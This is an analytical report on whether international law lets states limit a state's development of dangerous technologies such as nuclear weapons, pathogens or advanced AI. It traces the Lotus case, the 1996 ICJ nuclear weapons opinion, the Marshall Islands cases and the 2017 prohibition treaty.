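# Common interest and binding limits on dangerous technologies in international law

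## The starting rule: equal states bound by what they accept

International law is the body of rules that governs relations between states. There is no world legislature, so a rule usually binds a state because that state has accepted it, either by joining a treaty or by taking part in a practice that states regard as law. This works fairly well for matters that two governments can settle between themselves, such as a border or an extradition. It works less well when something one state does at home could affect everyone, as with nuclear weapons, work on dangerous pathogens, or advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the work of building more capable ones).

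Suppose a state builds a technology of this kind on its own soil, with its own money and engineers, and an accident or a bad decision could kill people on every continent. Other states want it to stop, or at least to accept limits. By what right may they limit it? We can ask separately whether a limit would be justified, whether existing law already contains one, and whether anybody could enforce it. Most people would grant that a shared interest in survival is a good reason for a limit, but a lawyer for the building state could agree and still ask which rule the state has broken.

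### Equality and domestic jurisdiction

The Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, bases it on the sovereign equality of its members. Under Article 2(1), all members have the same legal standing, and none is subject to another. They are equal only in standing, however, because the Charter also gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto there.

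Before 1923, Turkey did not have equal standing with other states. Under arrangements known as the Capitulations, foreign consular courts, rather than Turkish courts, tried foreigners for crimes in Turkey. The peace settlement signed at Lausanne abolished these arrangements. A few years later, Judge Weiss described Turkey as now the equal of other nations, with "no other sovereign than international law". On this view, an equal state is still bound by international law, though it is not subject to any other state.

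The lawyer would next cite Article 2(7), under which the Charter gives the United Nations no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a judgment on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state's domestic policy falls within its exclusive jurisdiction, provided that the policy violates no obligation of international law. Whether a laboratory well inside the border is a domestic matter therefore depends much less on its location than on whether the state already owes somebody a duty about it. Article 2(7) does not answer the other states' original question, which was whether such a duty exists.

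### Where obligations come from

Treaties are the simplest source of binding rules. A state that joins a treaty must keep it, and a state that stays out (a non-party) is in principle free of it. A treaty can cover almost any subject. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found nothing to prevent a state from binding itself by agreement even to hold free elections, since a state is "sovereign for the purpose of accepting a limitation of its sovereignty". The Court then found that Nicaragua had not done so. Its incoming government had included elections in the plans it presented to the Organization of American States in 1979, but the judges considered this an essentially political pledge, not a legal undertaking. A government can therefore make a public promise to an international body without being legally bound by it.

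Customary international law is unwritten law that forms where states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Lawyers call this acceptance opinio juris, the belief of states that the law requires or permits what they are doing. Votes at the United Nations can be evidence of that belief. The judges in the Nicaragua case treated states' consent to a 1970 General Assembly declaration on friendly relations as more than a restatement of the Charter, a step that *The Right to Development as a guideline for arms control* describes as imaginative. The resolution showed what states already took the law to be, but did not become law by itself.

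Courts also draw on general principles of law that national legal systems share, such as good faith. These mostly fill gaps between other rules and seem unlikely to supply a ban on a particular technology.

Security Council decisions differ from all of these because members of the United Nations agree in advance, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry them out. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order measures such as cutting off trade and communications, and its order binds even states that had no vote on it. Such a decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any permanent member can veto it. A state still consents, but only once, on joining, and it cannot withdraw that consent when it dislikes a decision. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, has no comparable power. Article 11 allows it to make recommendations on disarmament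 and the regulation of armaments.

### The Lotus case

A lawyer for the building state would most want to cite the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and the collier's captain. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

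France argued that Turkey needed to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction over a foreigner's conduct on a foreign ship, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In September 1927 the Court sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, expressed in treaties or in generally accepted usages, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". It added that a state's discretion to extend its laws and courts to events abroad is wide and "only limited in certain cases by prohibitive rules". Later lawyers generalised these remarks into the Lotus principle, that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. The principle favours the building state, because the states that want a limit must show that a rule imposes one.

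There are reasons to be cautious about relying on the case. The judges split six to six, and the President's casting vote decided it, although one of the six dissenters, Judge Moore, objected only to a point about the Turkish penal code. Judge Loder rejected the reasoning outright, and Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, thought the reasoning reflected an age with few international institutions. The dispute was also about the reach of criminal courts, not about anything that could endanger the world.

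Lotus is also an odd case to cite in defense of a state building a dangerous technology, because the judges upheld the freedom of Turkey, the state that had suffered the harm. The Permanent Court of International Justice relied on the fact that the effects of Demons's alleged negligence fell on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory. But the Court also said that the "first and foremost" restriction on any state is that it may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it. This restriction does help the building state, since it keeps foreign inspectors out of the laboratory until the state agrees to admit them.

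The judgment also addresses custom. France argued that after collisions only the courts of the ship's own country ever prosecuted, and that this showed a tacit rule. The Court answered that, even if this were true, it would prove only that states had often abstained from prosecuting. A customary rule would exist only if they had abstained because they were "conscious of having a duty to abstain". This test is hard to meet for new technologies. States may not have built a certain device because it costs too much or because nobody knows how, and such restraint creates no law however long it lasts.

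### Armaments and the words "or otherwise"

Nearly sixty years later, the International Court of Justice took a similar line on weapons. The United States had trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and cited among its reasons a Nicaraguan military build-up that it considered excessive and proof of aggressive intent. In paragraph 269 of its 1986 judgment, the Court declined to assess this allegation. It held that international law contains no rules limiting the level of a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to every state without exception.

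This is probably the best single authority the building state has, and the Charter of the United Nations is consistent with it. Article 26 makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments and requires it to submit them to the members.

But the words "or otherwise" allow a state to accept a rule without signing anything, most obviously through custom. For example, in the same judgment the International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached its obligation under customary international law not to intervene in the affairs of another state. Paragraph 269 is therefore compatible with a customary limit on a weapon, if one exists, but it rules out a limit based only on how large or alarming the arsenal looks from abroad. It does not address the harder question of whether a state can count as having accepted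 a custom that it never endorsed. The judges were answering one argument about one country's army, and nobody had asked them about a technology that might injure third states by accident.

### Whom a duty is owed to, and how strong it is

The other states may then argue instead that the danger threatens the international community as a whole, and that one state's consent cannot be decisive for something that concerns everyone. In law, "the international community as a whole" means all states together as the holder of legal interests that no single state owns, not an organisation with officials and a power to make rules.

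The International Court of Justice gave the idea its standard form in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), a dispute between Belgium and Spain. The Court distinguished the duties a state owes to another state in the field of diplomatic protection from those it owes to the international community as a whole. Duties of the second kind are called obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"), and every state has a legal interest in seeing them performed because the rights at stake are important. The Court's examples included the bans on aggression and genocide.

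If an obligation is owed erga omnes, any state may complain of its breach. By contrast, the International Court of Justice remarked in the Nicaragua case that even if Nicaragua's pledge of elections had been legally binding, the United States could not have insisted on its fulfilment, because Nicaragua had made it to the Organization of American States. Erga omnes status does not create the obligation, however, and in Barcelona Traction the Court traced these obligations to other rules, such as the outlawing of genocide.

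The ban on genocide also shows that a ban does not become wider because every state has an interest in it. In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion (an authoritative but non-binding answer to a legal question from a UN body), some states argued that using nuclear weapons would kill so many people that it would fall under the prohibition of genocide. The judges replied that the prohibition would be relevant only if there were intent against a group as such, which the Genocide Convention requires, and that the number of deaths could not replace that intent. *Obligations Erga Omnes as Multilateral Obligations in International Law* (Féliz de Jesús, 2012) found little agreement on how new obligations erga omnes arise or how to identify them. This uncertainty is weak grounds for telling a state that it already has such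 an obligation.

Jus cogens norms are those from which no state may depart, even by treaty, so an agreement between two states to invade a third would be void. Here too, a norm's rank is useful only once one knows what the norm prohibits. Bedjaoui, who presided over the Court in 1996, had no doubt that the ban on weapons with indiscriminate effects belongs to jus cogens. The Court did not decide the point, because the General Assembly had not asked about the nature of the rules. Bedjaoui still voted for an opinion that reached no definite answer on whether a state whose survival is at stake may lawfully use nuclear weapons.

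### Building a technology and using it

So far, "limit" has covered several activities: researching a technology, developing it into something that works, possessing it, testing it and using it. Weapons law treats these separately. The title of the Biological Weapons Convention lists development, production and stockpiling, and the title of the Chemical Weapons Convention adds use.

International law restricts use the most, because the Charter's rule on force and the law of armed conflict both apply to use against another state. Testing can also have effects across borders, and New Zealand took France to court over nuclear tests. Paragraph 269 applies most directly to possession. In the 1996 proceedings, some states argued that the 1986 remark was about having weapons and was irrelevant to threatening or using them.

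The same caution applies to findings that something is unlawful. When the General Assembly requested the opinion from the International Court of Justice, it wrote in the preamble that the "continuing existence and development" of nuclear weapons posed serious risks to humanity, but it asked only whether their "threat or use" is permitted. A finding that some use is unlawful does not make it unlawful to build the weapons, still less to study how to build them. Neither the 1986 judgment nor the question answered in 1996 is about research.

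This may not matter much for a bomb, since the worst harm normally happens only if someone decides to use it. But a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can kill people abroad even if no government used it against anyone. The rules on force and armed conflict, where international law is most developed, would hardly apply to such an escape.

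## What the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion decided

In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The question was a strong test for an argument from common interest, since a large nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in it. Twenty-eight states sent written statements. Some states argued that the Court would be making law if it answered. The judges voted thirteen to one to answer, and replied in paragraph 18 that the Court "states the existing law and does not legislate". They kept to this fairly strictly, which explains much of what they decided.

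### The word "permitted"

Some governments argued that the Assembly's wording, which asked whether the law permits nuclear weapons, wrongly implied that a state needs permission. In their view, a state may use any weapon that no treaty or custom forbids. They relied on the Lotus judgment and on the Court's 1986 remark about levels of armaments. Other governments doubted that the Lotus passages still applied in such different circumstances.

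The dispute over the word "permitted" was about the burden of proof, which the Lotus principle places on those who assert a limit. Without that principle, states with nuclear weapons might have had to point to a rule in their favour. The International Court of Justice did not decide who bore the burden. It observed in paragraph 22 that the nuclear-weapon states taking part either accepted or did not dispute that international law, and humanitarian law in particular, restricted what they could do. The argument about "permitted" therefore made no real difference to the answer.

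The Court neither endorsed nor rejected the Lotus principle. It left the principle alone because the nuclear-weapon states conceded that the law of war governs their weapons. A government building a technology in peacetime might make no such concession, and the burden of proof could then decide the case.

Later in the opinion, the judges came close to choosing after all. They found in paragraph 52 that no rule specifically authorises the use of nuclear weapons, but also that no rule makes a weapon's legality depend on authorisation. States have made the use of certain weapons illegal by prohibiting it. The Court then looked for a prohibition, which is the approach a supporter of the Lotus principle would have recommended.

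### Environmental law and the scale of the danger

Before that search, the judges considered whether a broader body of law already settled the matter. Some states argued that any use of nuclear weapons would breach environmental law. They cited a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which bars methods of warfare likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. They also cited the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 and the Rio Declaration of 1992, which address a state's duty not to damage the environment beyond its borders. Other states questioned whether these texts were binding and said the main purpose of environmental treaties was to protect nature in peacetime.

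The International Court of Justice gave the first group an important point in paragraph 29, where it recognised that international law already requires every state to ensure that activities under its authority respect the environment in other countries and in areas that no state controls. Later decisions on cross-border harm build on this statement, but it changed little in 1996. The judges did not believe that states could have meant their environmental treaties to require total restraint in war and so give up self-defence (paragraph 30). A state must instead take environmental damage into account when it judges whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. Environmental law therefore did not specifically ban the use of nuclear weapons (paragraph 33), and a government that had considered the fallout over its neighbours could still attack.

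This reasoning depends on self-defence, so it applies poorly in peacetime. A state that tests a device or runs a dangerous laboratory is not repelling an armed attack. In paragraph 32, the Court also recalled that its 1995 order on nuclear testing had mentioned states' obligations to respect and protect the natural environment. It did not explain in 1996 how strict those obligations are outside war.

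The judges then described nuclear weapons themselves, in about as strong a statement of common danger as one could expect from a court (paragraph 35). They said that the weapons' destructive power cannot be contained in space or time, that they could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", and that radiation could harm people not yet born. But the Court concluded only that it had to take these characteristics into account to apply the existing law correctly (paragraph 36). It did not ask whether a danger on this scale could create a rule by itself.

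### Treaties that stopped short of a ban

The Charter's rules on force apply to every weapon without naming any (paragraph 39). Some states therefore argued that nuclear weapons fell under the older bans on poison and gas in the Hague texts of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument because states had in practice understood these bans to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and the parties had never treated them as referring to nuclear weapons. The Court noted that the pattern so far had been for states to outlaw weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, most recently the biological weapons convention of 1972 and the chemical weapons convention of 1993 (paragraph 57).

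In 1996 there was no such treaty for nuclear weapons, only many narrower ones. Paragraph 58 lists treaties limiting their manufacture, possession, deployment and testing. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, for instance, keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, and a 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Both sides relied on these treaties. Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that a complete ban was emerging from them. Defenders argued that the other parties to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty) had accepted that five states possess the weapons. Those five had also promised, with exceptions, not to use them against parties that had none, and the defenders argued that such promises made sense only if some uses were lawful.

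The judges decided in paragraph 62 that the treaties on making, possessing and testing nuclear weapons showed growing concern about them and might be "foreshadowing a future general prohibition" of their use, but did not themselves prohibit it. The nuclear-weapon states had reserved the right to use the weapons in certain circumstances, and no party to the regional treaties had objected to these reservations.

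The same treaties directly limit the development of nuclear weapons by restricting building and testing, and each binds the states that joined it. But the Court discussed them only as evidence about use, because that was the General Assembly's question.

### Why fifty years of non-use did not become custom

Opponents of nuclear weapons relied on customary law. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and they argued that such long restraint expressed a belief that use was unlawful. The nuclear-armed states and their supporters replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that circumstances that might justify doing so had fortunately never arisen.

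Both explanations predict the same conduct, so the conduct alone cannot show which is right. The International Court of Justice looked for custom in "the actual practice and opinio juris of States" (paragraph 64), and that practice included deterrence as well as non-use. For most of the Cold War, a number of states had discouraged attack by making their readiness to use nuclear weapons credible, and they still did. A state that publicly plans to use a weapon does not seem to regard all use as forbidden. The judges found states "profoundly divided" on what non-use meant, and could not find the necessary opinio juris (paragraph 67).

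The opponents also relied on a series of General Assembly resolutions, starting with resolution 1653 in 1961, that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. The Court said that whether a resolution is evidence of a customary rule depends on its content, the conditions in which states adopted it, and whether they believed it had legal force. It added that a series of resolutions can also show opinio juris developing over time (paragraph 70). The resolutions on nuclear weapons failed this test because several had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions (paragraph 71).

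In paragraph 72, the Court adds a less convincing argument. Resolution 1653 had applied general rules of customary law to nuclear weapons, and the judges inferred that the Assembly knew of no specific rule, since otherwise it could have cited one. That may well be right, but it doesn't prove much. The states behind the resolutions had argued that they were only confirming existing rules on the means of warfare. If those general rules already forbid nuclear weapons, the lack of a specific rule doesn't matter. The Court had to consider this possibility separately, under humanitarian law.

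In paragraph 73 the judges concluded that a customary ban could not yet emerge because of the tension between a "nascent opinio juris" and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". They did not explain whether deterrence counted because many states relied on it or because the states that owned the weapons did. Elsewhere they referred to an "appreciable section of the international community", which suggests that the number of states mattered, but they gave no figure. For a technology that only two or three states can build, near-universal restraint might still produce a custom if numbers matter, but those few states could prevent it if the owners' position matters most.

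A customary rule against developing a technology is harder to establish than one against using it. Opponents of nuclear weapons could at least point to fifty years without use, but when states are openly building a technology, there is no practice of abstaining to interpret.

### Humanitarian law and the survival of a state

The International Court of Justice found no specific ban, then turned to the general rules of war. It called two principles cardinal (paragraph 78). The first is that states must never attack civilians, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. The second is that states must not cause unnecessary suffering to combatants. All states must observe these fundamental rules, whether or not they have ratified the treaties that contain them (paragraph 79).

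The judges held in paragraph 86 that humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future", although a few had doubted that rules older than the atomic bomb could apply to it. This is probably the most useful passage in the opinion for anyone worried about new technology, because it means a state cannot claim exemption just by pointing out that its invention is newer than the law. But these rules govern how states fight and place few limits on what they build.

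The United Kingdom argued that some uses of nuclear weapons could comply with these rules, such as a low-yield strike on warships on the high seas or on troops in a sparsely populated area. Opponents replied that nobody can confine blast, heat and radiation to a lawful target. The Court accepted neither position in full. It said that no defender of limited use had explained exactly when such use would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out use (paragraph 94). It called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but said it could not be certain that every use would violate that law (paragraph 95).

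In paragraph 96 the Court cited every state's fundamental right to survival, and with it the right of self-defence. It also mentioned deterrence again, and the reservations that nuclear-weapon states had attached to their promises. In paragraph 97, the best-known part of the opinion, the Court said it could not reach a definitive conclusion on whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival is at stake.

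This fits badly with paragraph 42, which says that a proportionate use of force in self-defence must still meet the requirements of the law of armed conflict. If a nuclear strike would break those requirements, it is not obvious why the attacker's desperate situation should matter. The Court said only that it could not decide, not that survival overrides humanitarian law. It also recognised each state's right to survival but named no corresponding right of all states together, although it had found that these weapons could destroy civilization.

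### The votes

Fourteen judges took part. Their formal answers are in paragraph 105(2), and they voted on each part separately.

| Part | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | No specific authorisation of the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| B | No comprehensive and universal prohibition of their threat or use as such | 11–3 |
| C | A threat or use that violates the Charter's rules on force is unlawful | Unanimous |
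| D | A threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| E | A threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but no definite conclusion where a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, President's casting vote |
| F | A duty to pursue in good faith, and to conclude, negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

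Part E put two propositions to a single vote, so a judge could oppose it as too lenient or too strict. Three of the seven judges who voted against it (Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma) had also voted against part B, while the other four had voted for part B. The tie on part E therefore does not show that half the Court considered nuclear weapons lawful. For this report, part B is the firmer result, and it went against those who wanted to derive a ban from general law.

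### What carries over to building a weapon

The question was about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, so the opinion sets no limit on building them. The closest it comes is paragraph 48, which addresses some states' argument that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat of force. The International Court of Justice accepted that possession may suggest a readiness to use the weapons, but held that whether this is an unlawful threat depends on whether the use the state has in mind would be unlawful. A state that keeps an arsenal for lawful self-defence would not be making an unlawful threat.

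This argument is weaker at earlier stages of a weapon's development, because an unfinished weapon is poorer evidence of a plan to attack than a finished one, and a research programme is poorer evidence still. There may be no plan to use a mostly civilian technology, such as advanced AI, against anyone, in which case the law on threats would not apply.

In part E, the judges could not rule out that using nuclear weapons might be lawful in an extreme case. This also makes it difficult to argue that general law already forbade every state to build them in preparation for such a case. A lawyer for a state building them would make this point, and would add that in paragraph 57 the Court described bans on weapons of mass destruction as coming from specific treaties.

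The other states have a fair but limited reply. The Court did not hold that states are free to develop whatever they like, because it was not asked to decide that. It also left the peacetime duty to the environment intact, and creating a danger may breach that duty even if no rule forbids the technology by name. This argument would still depend on harm beyond the border and would not establish a prohibition on development.

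### The duty to negotiate

The General Assembly had not asked about disarmament, but the judges raised it in paragraph 98, saying that continuing disagreement over weapons as deadly as nuclear weapons would harm international law and the stability of the international order. They thought complete nuclear disarmament was the best way to end the disagreement, and they found a legal basis for it in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

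Under Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. In paragraph 99, the International Court of Justice held that this is more than a duty to try, and that the parties must achieve a precise result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. They must conclude the negotiations as well as pursue them.

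It is not clear how a single state could comply with this duty, because no state can conclude a treaty alone. The Court did not say whether a state that negotiates sincerely is in breach when the others refuse. Perhaps the sensible reading is that a state may not attend talks for decades with no intention of finishing them. The Court also did not say that a state must give up its weapons before the negotiations succeed.

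Even so, this is the closest the opinion comes to limiting the weapons themselves. In paragraph 103 the judges called fulfilling Article VI an objective of vital importance to the whole international community. They used this common interest to explain why the duty matters, but they based the duty itself on a treaty that states had signed.

### Whether the duty binds states outside the treaty

India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Do they have to negotiate too?

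Part F declares that an obligation exists without saying whom it binds, which can suggest that it binds everyone. The International Court of Justice was more guarded in paragraph 100, where it said that the obligation "formally concerns" the 182 states that were then parties, and described them as the vast majority of the international community. It added that General Assembly resolutions on nuclear disarmament had repeatedly passed unanimously, and that any realistic search for disarmament needs the cooperation of all states.

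A lawyer arguing for a universal duty would stress the word "formally", as a hint that the duty goes further in substance, and would rely heavily on the unanimous resolutions. Nobody voted against these, so they avoid the defect that the judges found in the resolutions on use. But the two that the Court cited, from 1946 and 1954, are not very strong evidence of a legal duty. In the first, the Assembly set up a commission to make proposals, and in the second it concluded that states should make a further effort to agree. Both read more like policy than like statements of what the law requires.

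Disarmament needs everyone's cooperation, which is a good reason to want India to join negotiations, but it does not show that India has accepted a duty to do so. The judges also spent ten paragraphs testing practice and opinio juris on the use of nuclear weapons, but they did not examine what states outside the treaty had done or believed about negotiation.

In December 1996, after the opinion, the General Assembly called on all states, not only parties to the treaty, to fulfil the obligation by starting talks in 1997 on a convention that would ban the development, production, testing and use of nuclear weapons. It has passed a similar resolution every year since, but the earlier unanimity did not last. In 2013 a resolution calling for urgent compliance with legal obligations on disarmament, and for urgent negotiations on such a convention, passed by 137 votes to 28, with 20 abstentions.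 Under the test the Court used in 1996, divided votes like this are doubtful evidence of custom. There is a respectable argument for a customary duty to negotiate, but the 1996 opinion did not establish one for states outside the treaty.

### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands under a United Nations trusteeship. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands sought a binding answer by filing applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine states it believed to possess nuclear weapons. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in advance. The Marshall Islands invited the other six (China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) to accept the court's jurisdiction for these cases, and none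 did.

The Marshall Islands based its case against the United Kingdom on both Article VI and customary law. It claimed, among other things, that the United Kingdom was violating its obligations by improving the quality of its nuclear weapons while failing to pursue negotiations to end the arms race. If the judges had agreed, the duty to negotiate would in effect have limited the building of better weapons in the meantime.

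In *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom* (2016), the International Court of Justice did not reach the merits. It held that it had no jurisdiction because no legal dispute had existed between the two governments when the case began. A dispute requires that the states held opposed views on whether one of them was meeting an obligation, and that the respondent was aware, or "could not have been unaware", of the opposition.

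The Marshall Islands relied chiefly on two speeches. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear-armed states to intensify their efforts towards disarmament, which the judges considered an appeal rather than an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshall Islands said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. But the conference was about the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, the United Kingdom did not attend, and the speech did not specify what the United Kingdom had done wrong.

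The Marshall Islands also cited the 2013 resolution, which it had voted for and the United Kingdom had opposed. The judges replied that inferring a legal dispute from such votes requires considerable care, since a resolution may contain many propositions and a state's vote does not show its view of each one. The application itself could not create the dispute either, because the United Kingdom would then have had no chance to respond before being taken to court.

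The judges split eight to eight on this objection, and President Abraham's casting vote decided it. They then found, by nine votes to seven, that they could not proceed to the merits. Bedjaoui, who had presided in 1996 and whom the Marshall Islands had chosen as its judge for this case, was on the losing side both times. The court dismissed the case on a narrow ground, which a state bringing a similar claim could try to avoid by first sending the respondent a specific complaint.

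The other two cases, against India and Pakistan, would have tested whether the duty binds states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) in the India case, the Marshall Islands had to base its claim on customary law alone, and it did the same against Pakistan. The law firm Fietta reports in *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* that the Court dismissed each case by nine votes to seven, again because it found no dispute. The Court has therefore never ruled on whether the customary duty exists, and in the United Kingdom judgment it described the duty only as "asserted".

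Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also objected on substance. It argued in *The Republic of Marshall Islands v. Pakistan* that the obligations in the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not concern Pakistan, and that an order against Pakistan alone would have no practical legal effect because negotiations by their nature involve many states. The second argument is partly right, since a court cannot produce a disarmament treaty by ordering one government to negotiate. But a court could still find that a government had broken a duty to negotiate by refusing to take part, because a state can refuse on its own.

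The Express Tribune (2016) reported that, after the judgment, Pakistan's Foreign Office said the outcome vindicated its position that its nuclear programme falls exclusively within its domestic jurisdiction. The dismissal does not support that position, because the judges never considered whether Pakistan owes other states a duty concerning its programme.

### The 2017 prohibition treaty

While these cases were pending, states without nuclear weapons were moving towards the specific ban that the Court had not found in 1996. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces the treaty to a group of these states that wanted to advance disarmament by drawing attention to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. States adopted the treaty in 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021.

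Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty expressly covers development as well as the use at issue in 1996. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News reported in *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) that the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. Together, the parties and signatories make up slightly more than half of the world's states.

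The campaign group Reaching Critical Will argues in *Nuclear weapon ban* that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons fills a significant gap in international law, because nuclear weapons had been the only weapons of mass destruction without a comprehensive ban. This is true for the treaty's parties. But in part B the Court had looked for a prohibition that was both comprehensive and universal, and the treaty is not universal. The nuclear powers remain outside it, as The Astana Times noted in *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*, so the treaty does not change their obligations.

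The ban could bind states that have not joined the treaty only if it were customary law. The treaty is better evidence of opinio juris than the old resolutions, because states that join it accept legal obligations rather than just voting for a text. But most states have not ratified it, and the obstacle the judges described in 1996 remains. At the review conference, the president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, said there were more than 12,000 warheads and that he expected the global arsenal to grow. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. According to Rahman, this left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

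The treaty's parties must designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible end of existing nuclear-weapons programmes, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). So far, no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

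## Whether a common interest can bind a state that has not consented

The treaties on nuclear weapons bind only the states that joined them, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice found no general ban that covers the rest. States that want to limit a government outside these treaties therefore need a more ambitious argument. They can argue that consent is no longer the only basis of international law, and that some interests are important enough to bind a state even if it has accepted no rule about them.

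The International Court of Justice judges who gave the 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons disagreed about whether a common interest can bind a state that has not consented. All fourteen attached a declaration or opinion of their own, which *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* takes as a sign of how widely their views differed. Several of them addressed the Lotus principle, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, which the Court's collective opinion had not addressed.

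### Coexistence and cooperation

Bedjaoui rarely wrote separate statements, but his casting vote had carried part E, and he felt he had to explain his understanding of it. He argued that the 1927 Lotus judgment belonged to a law of coexistence, which mainly kept independent states from interfering with one another. International organisations had since multiplied, and a law of cooperation was gradually replacing it. He pointed to obligations erga omnes, jus cogens and the common heritage of mankind (a status that states have given to the resources of the deep seabed, which none of them may claim). These ideas are hard to explain if international law consists only of agreements between individual states. Technology had also changed, since nobody in 1927 could have wiped out the human race almost at once.

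He concluded that international law does not authorise an act merely by not expressly prohibiting it. The judges of 1927 found no prohibition and so ruled in Turkey's favour, whereas those of 1996 did not decide either way, and states could not treat that uncertainty as permission.

Bedjaoui also thought it "quite foolhardy" to rank a state's survival above mankind's without hesitation, because a state that uses nuclear weapons to save itself may start an escalation that endangers all mankind. He described a conflict between fundamental principles, neither of which can be reduced to the other, and did not say that mankind's survival must always come first.

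The declaration probably gives the other states little help, because it contains some large concessions. Bedjaoui called international law ultimately "no more than the creation of the States themselves", and he held that the old rule was defunct but its successor did not yet exist. A state that acts in the interval cannot claim legal approval, but to hold it responsible the others must still name an obligation it has broken. In another text, published by the parliamentary disarmament network PNND, he admitted that the Court's 1986 remark on levels of armaments could at first glance cause dismay, and he even suggested that one might extend it to the nature of a state's armaments.

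He did assert one duty for all states, not only the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and achieve it. But he based this duty on custom, citing fifty years of at least formal unanimity, so he was still relying on what states had collectively accepted. Schwebel (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, thought such a duty would be dubious for non-parties. Nobody had argued for it in the proceedings, and he could not easily reconcile it with the fundamentals of international law.

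### The reply from consent

*Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (1996) drew the opposite conclusion from the same part E. Guillaume reasoned that international law rests on sovereignty and therefore originates in the consent of states. If the law does not address a state's use of nuclear weapons to save itself, the state remains free to act as it intends. He concluded that deterrence was lawful and that the Court should have had the courage to say so explicitly.

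He offered two pieces of evidence that international law works by prohibition. First, treaties on particular weapons forbid them, which would seem unnecessary if states already needed permission. Second, a Tokyo court had remarked in *Shimoda v. The State*, its 1963 decision on the atomic bombings, that a new weapon is legal as long as international law does not prohibit it.

Neither is conclusive, as *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) explains. States may want a treaty to settle details even where the conduct is already unlawful. In 1946, for example, the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, called for a convention against it. The Tokyo judges had found that international law prohibited the bombings, so they did not need to consider what would follow if it did not.

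Guillaume's better argument, in his closing paragraph, was that a judge must not take the legislator's place. States had moved a long way towards prohibiting nuclear weapons but had not finished, and the Court could not do it for them. Schwebel similarly warned against confusing "the international law we have with the international law we need". One can accept this objection without believing that every duty requires consent, because the international community can perhaps bind a state that dissents even though fourteen judges cannot act in its place.

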